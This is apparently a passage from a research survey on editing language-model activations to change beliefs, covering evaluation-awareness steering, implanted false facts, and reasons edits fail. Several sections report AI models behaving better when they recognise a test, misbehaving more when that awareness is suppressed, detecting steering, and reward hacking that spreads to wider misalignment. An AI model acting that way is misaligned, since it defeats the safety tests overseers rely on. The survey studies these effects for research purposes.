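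Vitenko also ran 789 steered solutions through the model again with and without the edits, keeping the words the same. For 99.1% of later tokens, the probability changed by less than 20%. So the edits seem to work mainly by changing the next paragraph, whose text then guides the rest of the solution, and they leave little behind in the stored activations.

The edited text also describes the model's next step rather than a belief. At one point, the model had calculated an area of 624 when the problem gave it as 288. The explanation included this contradiction, and the continue edit replaced only the prediction that the model would look for a mistake. To test a change of belief, Vitenko could have rewritten the explanation so that the two numbers agreed, then checked whether the model used the area correctly later.

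Such an edit would need a more faithful explanation than this system gives. On reasoning text, the rebuilt activations captured only about 30% of the variation in the originals, and the explanation of that step quoted a sentence the model never wrote.

### Steering a model's sense that it is being tested

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass safety tests without being safe. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B could distinguish test prompts from real use, and classified current safety tests as tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open models it surveyed almost never mentioned this awareness in scenarios designed to tempt them into misbehaving. Researchers have therefore tried to remove the awareness by steering.

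*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest design. Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents saying that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) when it is being tested but not in real use, and that a certain cue always means a test. They then trained it further to reinforce the habit in test settings. When they added a steering vector meant to reduce its awareness of being tested, the model wrote code during tests as it would in real use.

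The researchers had built the vector from the original model, before it learned anything about type hints. The vector must therefore have acted on something the original model already represented, and was not simply a direction for leaving out type hints in tests. The new habit apparently came to depend on that representation. This is better evidence for a changed belief than most steering results provide, although it concerns a single habit that they trained into the model.

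Telling a model something in the prompt can work better than steering it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model whose output contains a marker more often when it thinks it is being tested. A line in the prompt saying that this was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to nearly zero. Steering vectors had less effect, as did a line saying that the model was deployed, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. A vector for "deployment" has the same ambiguity, so an experimenter needs to decide which belief the edit should install.

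This kind of steering can also change more serious behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that it affected whether reasoning models complied with harmful requests. Mishra and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment on Claude 4.5, which gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. In one trial, the model showed misaligned behaviour in 8% of cases when a vector suppressed its test awareness.

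These results are consistent with the model no longer believing it is being tested, but also with the vector weakening its caution in general. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could ask the steered model whether an email it is about to send will reach a real person, then check whether it acts consistently with its answer. They could also let the model find a file that plainly belongs to a test. If the steering had changed a belief, the model should revise that belief after finding the file, whereas a model with weakened caution would behave as before.

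The model's written reasoning should also fit the change. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses a method that could test this. The researchers steer a model's decision to use a tool, and a judge compares the model's reasoning with and without the steering. They score cases where the decision changed separately from cases where it did not, and look for signs such as repeated hedging that adds no new information.

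Steering could also reveal to the model that it is being tested. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained seven models to detect steering vectors, and the best one detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms. Yet the trained models were easier to steer than the original models. A model could therefore detect the vector, infer that it is being tested, and still behave as though it were not.

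## Implanted facts: comparing prompts, weight edits and further training

If professional bakers baked cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C), recipes, ovens and safety rules would change too, but no simulator or formula can work out exactly how. The same is true of other facts about the real world, so researchers ask a model questions whose answers depend on the changed fact and judge whether its answers fit.

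Most of these experiments change a model's weights or its prompt, not its activations. They are relevant here because they include the most thorough tests of whether a model treats an implanted claim as true, and researchers could apply the same tests to activation edits.

### From one fact to its consequences

Early research on editing facts mostly tested whether a model still gave the new answer when the question was reworded. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, also tested whether the model accepted what the new fact implies. If an edit makes a model accept that a viper is a vertebrate, the model should also accept that a viper has a brain. Its answer about whether vipers are venomous should stay the same, because that doesn't depend on having a backbone.

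Hase and colleagues found that even without edits, their models (about 100 million parameters) gave the same answer to reworded questions less than 70% of the time and were only sometimes consistent about implications. They also changed beliefs one at a time and recorded which other answers changed. Many of the connections between beliefs made no sense, and a few beliefs affected a large share of all the others. An edit can therefore fail to change answers that should follow from it and also change unrelated ones.

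Cohen and colleagues later built RippleEdits, a larger set of questions about the wider effects of an edit. In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) explain the main categories of RippleEdits with an edit that changes who the US president is. The edited model should give the new name when asked for the US head of state, and should name the new president's son when asked for the president's son. It should also give the new name when a question identifies the country indirectly, such as who is president of the country where Hollywood is. Its answer about the country's capital should not change.

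Edited models often fail questions that take two steps (multi-hop questions). In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) tested ROME, which changes one fact by rewriting the weights of one layer. In GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), ROME changed the stated fact in 96% of cases. The edited model correctly answered 22% of the questions that build on the new answer (the president's son) and none of those that reach the edited subject indirectly (the Hollywood question). In Llama 2 7B, the figures were 99%, 20% and 4%.

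When Cao and colleagues instead put the new fact in GPT2-XL's prompt with some worked examples, the model gave the stated fact just as often but correctly answered only 9% and 0% of the two-step questions. ROME's low scores therefore partly reflect the models' general weakness at such questions.

### A world with hotter ovens

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a larger model on a much wider range of consequences. They measured belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They checked whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (generality), whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether the model's activations resemble those for true statements (internal representation).

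They implanted 24 false claims, which they grouped by how plausible the model would find them beforehand:

| Class | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Events shortly before it ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
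| Egregious errors | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

The cake claim is in the last class, partly because it comes with other bad advice, such as using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. Changing one fact leaves many others undecided. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for example, a year on Earth might have a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. The context can settle some of these questions, giving the experimenter a more definite edited world to compare the model with.

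They then tried three ways to implant each claim in Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Prompting.** Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) designed to make the claim convincing, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Weight editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changes the weights of a single layer so that a subject leads to a new answer, for instance so that the best temperature for baking a cake becomes 450°F. It handles only short statements, so the researchers broke the universe context into many of them.
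- **Synthetic document finetuning.** A language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, in which the claim is true. The researchers then trained Llama on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Breaking a description into short statements causes a problem for weight editing. A statement such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it to the rest of the story. But if the statement includes the missing context, the method links the new answer to the extra words as well as to the subject. Making more edits for each claim didn't reliably help.

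The variety of the documents also mattered. When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 rewordings of the universe context instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions about consequences. Repeating a claim may be enough to teach a model the answer, but the model seems to need many different contexts to learn what follows from it.

### Using a claim and defending it

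To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks in which the implanted claim would matter. For the cake claim, they asked a model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Maintenance spending depends on oven temperature only through several steps, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fit the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

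Prompting and document training both did well on these tests, though less well on egregious claims. Weight editing mostly failed. One false claim was that traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, the prompted model and the document-trained model both cited the invented research behind this claim. The weight-edited model gave a sensible answer that didn't mention the research.

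On this evidence, a good prompt seems nearly as effective as training, but the two differed in tests of robustness. The researchers told the models, "You were just finetuned on something false," and asked them to answer from common sense. They also asked the models to find errors in text that supported the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns.

Prompted models often abandoned the implanted claim, while document-trained models mostly kept it unless it was egregiously false. One such claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022. After the warning about false training, the document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed, but the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected it.

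A model can therefore use a claim throughout a complicated task without believing it. A prompted model still has the original fact in its weights, much as the unedited tokens in the story about the key still encode drawer A, and challenging the model can make it return to that fact. Any test of an edited belief should include such a challenge.

A model trained on documents about an inverse-cube law of gravity showed the reverse problem. It used the law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. The training had changed how the model calculated without fully changing its judgment of the law. With only one of these tests, the edit would have looked like either a complete success or a failure.

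Longer reasoning rarely changed the model's position, which switched in at most 10% of cases across the claims in this experiment. One Qwen3-32B response mentioned that bakers commonly recommend 350°F and compared the two temperatures, but still gave 450°F as the answer. The low switching rate is weaker evidence of belief than it sounds, because the model rarely switched in either direction, from false to true or from true to false, once it had taken a position. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model may never have learned in training to use reasoning to question its beliefs.

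They also tested whether the models were just pretending. They instructed an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, then gave it situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. For subtle technical errors and events before the cutoff, the pretending model abandoned the claim much more often than the document-trained model did. This is good evidence against simple role-play, though it cannot rule out a role that the model never leaves.

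Even a firmly held belief should respond to good evidence. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, the document-trained models often gave up the false claim. But a detailed account of the false world had a similar effect on the ordinary model, which had learned the truth in its original training. Most types of implanted claim were therefore no more fragile than real knowledge on this test.

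### Does the model represent the claim as true?

Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish true statements from false ones on ordinary subjects, then applied it to statements about the implanted claims. They counted a claim as implanted when the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. By this measure, prompting and document training both worked for most claims other than the egregious ones.

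But the prompted models had often dropped the same claims when challenged. A truth probe can therefore have the same weakness as the downstream tasks, because it shows how the model represents a statement in one context but not whether that representation will last.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they had not trained the model on. They then trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. They call these probes adversarial because the probes' training data includes implanted claims with the correct labels.

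These probes detected most of the false claims. They missed all of the document-trained claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events shortly before it. The true claims in the training data make it harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising synthetic documents.

However, one of the probes may have picked out some claims because the synthetic documents presented them as surprising, and not because the model represented them as false. The documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" much more often than ordinary web pages did, and the researchers found that the probe relied partly on features for what is normal or conventional.

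Document training can also make a model bring up a claim where it doesn't belong. After training on false results for an ALS drug, a model could mention the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data reduced this, as did starting each synthetic document with a special tag. The model learns to associate the subject with the tag, so it raises the subject less often elsewhere. Without these precautions, the same training can produce both a well-integrated belief and a bias towards mentioning it.

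### A belief that failed to guide later training

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test to get a high score without doing the task. Models that learn to do this can also start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling the model in a prompt during training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehaviour.

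Jose and Stastny tried to install the same view beforehand by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix faults. The model passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. It described reward hacking favourably, kept to this view in debates, and approved more of its own attempts to cheat.

They then trained the model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which rewarded cheating. If the model had fully absorbed the new view, learning to cheat should not have made it misbehave elsewhere. But it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the other models. A prompt with much the same message did prevent the wider misbehaviour in models that had not been trained on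 the documents.

Document training can affect what a model learns later in other cases. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that later learned to cheat adopted those views. The researchers suggest that document training can add a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad behaviour.

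The result doesn't show that the cake claim was shallow, because Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims, and whether cheating is acceptable is a value judgment. The documents also increased misbehaviour on one test before the model had learned to cheat, so they may have strengthened the association they were meant to break. But later training, like a new event in the story about the drawers, shows what the model does with a belief when circumstances change. Questions and debates leave this out, and the earlier tests did not predict what the model did here.

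### Steering a fact and its implications

Researchers have tested activation edits this way much less. Scialanga and colleagues designed SAKE to change a fact and its implications together, without changing any weights. For each edit, a language model writes many rewordings of the fact and some questions whose answers depend on it, such as who the president's son is. The researchers then collect two sets of activations at the last token and last layer. One set comes from the ordinary prompts. The other comes from prompts with added instructions that make the model give the new answer, such as telling it to repeat a sentence containing that answer.

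SAKE fits a linear map from the first set to the second:

$$m(h) = Ah + b, \qquad b = \mu_t - A\mu_s$$

Here $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the averages of the original and target activations. The mapped activations have the same average as the target ones, and the matrix $A$ makes them vary in the same way. When a new prompt is similar enough to those used to build the edit, SAKE applies the map before the model produces its next token.

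On the RippleEdits questions, SAKE beat ROME in both models. With SAKE, GPT2-XL correctly answered 50% of the questions that build on the new fact and 33% of those that reach the edited subject indirectly, compared with 39% and 17% with ROME. When prompts cast doubt on the new answer or stated that the old one was right, the edited model still gave the new answer in 92% to 99% of cases with SAKE, compared with 1% to 33% with ROME.

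SAKE edits the activation after the last layer, so no later layer can use the edited activation and the cache doesn't store it. The edit can affect later text only through the words the model writes. SAKE therefore cannot change the state from which the model computes, even though its results look like a fairly deep belief by the standards of generality and robustness.

This also explains why SAKE's edit holds when the new answer is challenged. Even if the challenge made the model return to the old answer internally, SAKE would still replace it at the end. The model also doesn't have to work out the edit's implications, because the researchers included examples of them when they built it.

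Cao and colleagues developed a related method, MEGA, that edits many layers from the middle of the network onwards. They chose the layers by measuring which parts of a model contribute to the new answer after a successful weight edit. They compared the methods on 120 edits from RippleEdits. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column covers other questions about the edited subject, where the answers should not change.

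| Model and method | Stated fact | Builds on the new fact | Reaches the subject indirectly | Other facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, ROME | 96 | 22 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT2-XL, SAKE | 45 | 60 | 35 | 38 |
| GPT2-XL, MEGA | 80 | 28 | 45 | 32 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 99 | 20 | 4 | 53 |
| Llama 2 7B, SAKE | 47 | 13 | 24 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEGA | 82 | 7 | 25 | 33 |

In GPT2-XL, SAKE scored higher on questions that build on the new fact than on the fact itself. That is odd if the model derives the consequences from the fact, but much less odd if SAKE learned them separately, though the two scores cover partly different edits. In Llama, SAKE's score on questions that build on the fact was far below the 44% that Scialanga and colleagues reported on the full set, so its advantage may depend on which edits a study includes.

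MEGA is a better candidate for a state change, since later layers can use what it writes. It also changed the stated fact more often than SAKE. But with MEGA, Llama answered only 7% of the questions that build on the new fact, and two-thirds of the answers that should have stayed the same changed. These are old models, and the results may differ in larger ones.

Slocum and colleagues did not test activation edits, and no one has run their full set of tests on SAKE or MEGA. The cake claim would be a good first test. An experimenter could steer a model towards 450°F, ask it to write code for a smart oven, and then ask it to criticise a recipe that uses that temperature. The weights would still hold the original fact, so the steered model might well behave like the prompted ones and go back to 350°F when challenged. With SAKE, the edit might not take effect in the first task, because a request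 for oven code may look nothing like the prompts the researchers used to build the edit.

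## How an edit can work for the wrong reason or only halfway

An edited model can give the expected answer without using the computation that normally produces it. Studies of editing methods have found several ways this can happen. They have also measured how often an edit changes too little or too much of the model, which helps explain why some edits change one answer but not related ones.

### The subspace illusion

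A fact such as the key's location should take up only a small part of what a layer encodes, so researchers often patch a single direction $v$ and leave the rest of the activation alone. If $h$ is the activation in the current run and $h'$ the one from the other run, the patch is

$$h^* = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

where $v$ has length 1. A common way to find $v$ is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired output. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that DAS can find a direction the model doesn't use for the task. Such a direction mixes a part that differs between the two runs but has no effect on the output with a dormant part, which could affect the output but barely changes on natural inputs.

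Their smallest example is a network with three neurons that returns whatever number it receives. For an input $x$, the neurons are $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is

$$y = -2h_2 + h_3$$

Only $h_3$ passes the number on. $h_1$ holds a copy that nothing reads, and $h_2$ would affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5, along the direction $v = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$, so the patch adds $(2, -2, 0)$ and produces $(3, -2, 1)$. The output is $4 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5, but $h_3$ is still 1. The output changed because the patch converted a difference between the runs in $h_1$, which the output ignores, into a change in $h_2$, which is zero in both runs.

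Two checks show that the edit works for the wrong reason. Patching $h_2$ alone changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs. Copying both $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the other run gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1. A direction is suspect when patching it works but patching the whole subspace that contains it fails.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the text stops just before the name. The model continues with "Mary". Earlier research had traced this to attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and to heads in later layers, which use that signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to play no part. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after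 it, then patched each between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. A successful patch should make the model prefer "John". The table shows how much of the model's preference for "Mary" each patch removed. Anything over 100% means the preference reversed.

| What the patch replaces | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
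| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction behaves like the one in the toy network. A direction trained on an MLP with random weights had an even larger effect, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP had learned.

They also patched facts in GPT-2 XL, for example from the prompt "The Colosseum is in" to the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". The trained directions changed the answers, but the effect disappeared once they removed the ignored part of each direction. They proved that any such patch is equivalent to a change in the layer's weights of the kind ROME makes. This may be why weight editing can change a fact even in a layer that doesn't store it.

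An illusory patch is bad evidence about where a model stores something, but it could still change the model's state. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP patch wrote nearly the same direction into the residual stream as the signal that later heads normally use, so those heads received a nearly normal input, though from an unusual source. In the toy network, by contrast, any additional component that read $h_3$ would still get the old number. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, where information can't bypass the edit, and checking more than the final output.

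### Activations that never occur naturally

The patch in the toy network set $h_2$ to −2, a value that no input would give it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such activations divergent and show that they are hard to avoid. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle. They also tested three common methods on language models, including adding an average difference. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than natural activations usually are from each other.

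A divergent activation can open a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit in which four numbers feed three units, and a total above zero means "class A":

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\ u_2 &= \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)\\ u_3 &= \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

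Each class has two natural activations. The average difference between the classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to a class B activation should turn it into a class A activation.

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
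| B edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but one works only through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural activation. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would conclude that the steering vector matches how the circuit represents class A.

The effects may also appear later. Grant and colleagues added a final layer that can also answer "class C", depending on $u_3$ and a number $c$ from the context. The edited activation that uses $u_3$ still gives class A while $c$ is below 0.75, but gives class C above that. Without the edit, the answer cannot be C for any $c$ below 1. They call this a dormant behavioural change. A one-step test in a single context would miss it. Since nobody can test every context, they recommend varying the context as widely as possible and reporting how far edited activations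 diverge.

Divergence from natural activations isn't always harmful. If later layers don't use the unnatural part of an activation, it has no effect on the answer. Some edits also have to create activations that can't occur naturally, as the successful edits to unreachable Othello boards did.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty while training the direction. For each edit, they average natural activations that already have the intended values. In the drawer example, these would come from ordinary stories with the key in drawer B and the coins where they were. Calling this average $h_{\text{CL}}$ (for "counterfactual latent"), they minimise

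$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h^* - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h^*, h_{\text{CL}})\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}}$ is the usual training objective and $\varepsilon$ sets the weight of the penalty.

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate. In a small artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty used without the usual objective cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy remained above 99%. The resulting edits also worked better on groups of classes left out of training, and lower divergence in training correlated with higher accuracy on those groups ($R^2 = 0.73$).

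Keeping edited activations closer to natural ones is a sensible precaution, but Grant and colleagues point out that it doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. It also requires natural examples of the edited state, so it could not help with Othello boards that no legal game can reach.

### Different vectors, same behaviour

Suppose an edit stays close to natural activations and produces the right behaviour. It would be tempting to conclude that its direction is the model's own representation of the property. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't establish this. For a small edit, the change in the output scores is approximately $\alpha J v$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength and the matrix $J$ describes how the scores respond to each activation. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some other direction $v_0$, then

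$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and the two vectors have the same effect. There are infinitely many such vectors whenever $J$ ignores even one direction.

An ignored part matters less in steering than in patching. The experimenter chooses the strength of a steering edit, so the ignored part has no effect. In patching, how far the activation moves depends on the difference between the runs, and an ignored part can supply that difference, as $h_1$ did in the toy network.

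Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality and truthfulness. Adding random perpendicular directions to the vectors changed the text by only 0.12 standard deviations on average in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They also built a second vector for each trait from the direction in which activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart, but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

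These small differences are hard to interpret because two vectors that both had very little effect would also look equivalent. The comparison is informative only where steering clearly changed the trait.

The mathematical argument is stronger, but $J$ depends on the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one answer may affect the next. Testing many follow-up events should therefore rule out some of the vectors that look equivalent on a single question. For example, Vitenko's two vectors for suppressing doubt looked alike on one measure but differed on another. Even if several vectors pass every test, the experimenter can conclude that they change the model's state, but not which of them, if any, matches the direction the model itself uses.

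### When other parts of the model compensate

An edit can also have less effect than expected because other components compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw this when they replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model during fact recall. In their examples, a later attention layer began to contribute more to the answer, and some MLP layers that normally worked against the answer did so less.

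Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the score rose after they removed a helpful head.

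Part of this self-repair has a simple cause. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves the rest of its contents slightly larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects, and they doubt that the rest has a single explanation.

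Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think that it does. They asked four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied these neurons' values on a scale $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons keep their original values, and at $\lambda = -1$ they take the values from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. For a later component $r$, the contribution to the original verdict followed a straight line:

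$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight. For example, with $\text{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$, it contributes −0.3 in the unedited model, 0.2 at the midpoint and 0.7 at $\lambda = -1$. The component follows the same rule before and after the edit, although the change in its contribution can look like a repair. Of 81 components that the edit could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at values in between fairly well.

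Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They tested one kind of task in the four models and one in GPT-2 Small. Counterweights explain some self-repair, but given these limits, they may not explain the varied effects that Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text.

Ahmad and colleagues' most important result for belief editing is that an edit can change the main neurons without changing the answer. When they fully swapped these neurons, the models' preference for the correct verdict fell by only 53% to 57%, so on average the models still favoured it.

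Some later components counteract the model's verdict, and they would do the same if the model had actually read the opposite statement. Their opposition therefore doesn't mean that the model is resisting the edit. An experimenter can measure how much these components reduce the edit's effect by holding them at their original values and seeing how much larger the effect becomes.

### Completeness and side effects

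Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured directly whether edits change enough of the target property and leave other properties unchanged. They used BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The verb should agree with "boy", so they edited the subject's grammatical number from singular to plural in the model's activations. This edit should leave the number of "keys" unchanged. They checked both nouns with separate probes, trained on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent.

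An edit's completeness is how closely the probe's reading of the target matches the intended value. Its selectivity is how little the reading of the other property changes:

$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*), \qquad S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}})}{m}$$

Here $\hat P$ is the probe's reading after the edit, $P^*$ is the target, $\delta$ is the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, and $m$ is the largest possible change. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 for the edited subject, completeness is 0.9. If its probability of "plural" for "keys" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the change is 0.3 out of a maximum of 0.9, so selectivity is 0.67. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

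The table gives results from BERT's last layer for three of the six methods tested, each at its most reliable strength.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear, switches the value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear, switches the value) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (linear, erases the value) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

No method scored well on both measures in every layer. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear methods such as FGSM were more reliable than AlterRep. Erasing worked badly almost everywhere, perhaps because every subject in an English sentence is singular or plural, so there is no natural activation for the edit to match.

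Stronger edits were generally more complete but also did more damage to the other property. The nonlinear methods affected BERT's choice of verb most at strengths above their most reliable setting. An experimenter who picks the strength that changes the output most may therefore cause more side effects than necessary.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used the same scores on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. Its new method was perfectly complete and more reliable than three older ones on all but one set of sentences.

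But perfect completeness means only that a probe reads the new value. The model's output may hardly change, as with the moving discs. These scores therefore work best alongside tests of behaviour, because a high score doesn't show that an edit succeeded, though a low one can explain why it failed.

### Why an edited model's answers may not fit together

At least five things could cause an edited model's answers to fit neither the original story nor the edited one. In one example, the story puts the key in drawer A and the coins in drawer B, and the edit moves the key to drawer B.

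| Cause | What it could look like | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The edit missed part of the state | The model places the key in drawer B, but leaves it out of the sack when Anna empties that drawer | Edit more of the positions and components that carry the location |
| The edit came too late | The model says "drawer B" whatever Anna does next | Make the same edit at earlier layers |
| The edit was too large | The model says "drawer B", then writes nonsense or gets unrelated questions wrong | Shrink the edit to the size of a natural difference, and try a random edit of the original size |
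| The edit moved a linked variable | The coins move too | Ask about the coins, and probe for their location |
| The unedited model was already incoherent | The model makes the same mistakes after reading a story that puts the key in drawer B | Give the unedited model that story and the same follow-up questions |

An edit made at too late a layer can produce the same answers as one that misses some token positions. Editing more positions should help if some were missed, but not if too few layers remain to use the new information, as with the deepest-layer edits in Othello. Moving an edit earlier can also allow later layers to undo it, because they may retrieve the old fact from unedited tokens. If an edit works only when repeated at several layers, that suggests later layers were restoring the old fact.

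Testing whether an edit is too large requires both controls in the table. If a random edit of the same size does similar damage, size is probably the problem. If the edit stops working when shrunk, as two function vectors did, its success at full size is weak evidence that it reproduces the model's own state. Reporting the distance between edited and natural activations also helps, because a small edit in an unusual direction can still produce unnatural activations.

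An edit meant to change one variable may also change another, either because the model represents the two together or because the edit itself mixes them. Either reason could explain the video edits that changed a mass's colour along with its speed. Building the edit from examples in which the two variables vary independently rules out the second reason, so if both still change, the model probably links them. Sometimes both should change. If the key were tied to the coins, an edit that moved the key should move the coins too.

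It makes sense to start with the unedited model, because this control requires no edit and sets a ceiling for all the others. Let $c$ be the share of follow-up questions the model answers correctly after reading a story with the key in drawer B. Let $f$ be how often it gives those same answers after reading the original story, and $e$ how often it does so after the edit. The edit has then produced

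$$\frac{e - f}{c - f}$$

of the effect of reading the fact. If $c$ is 80%, $f$ is 10% and $e$ is 59%, the share is 0.7, a better result than 59% suggests. Da Silva and colleagues make a similar comparison when they plot the accuracy of function vectors between the same model's accuracy with no examples and with five.

Ahmad and colleagues instead test only pairs of statements that the unedited model judges correctly. This excludes the model's existing mistakes from the test but may leave an easier set of questions.

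An average can hide differences, so the experimenter should also compare the edited and unedited models question by question. If neither model's answer puts the key in the sack, the model probably can't follow that event. If only the edited model gets it wrong, the edit is more likely to be at fault.
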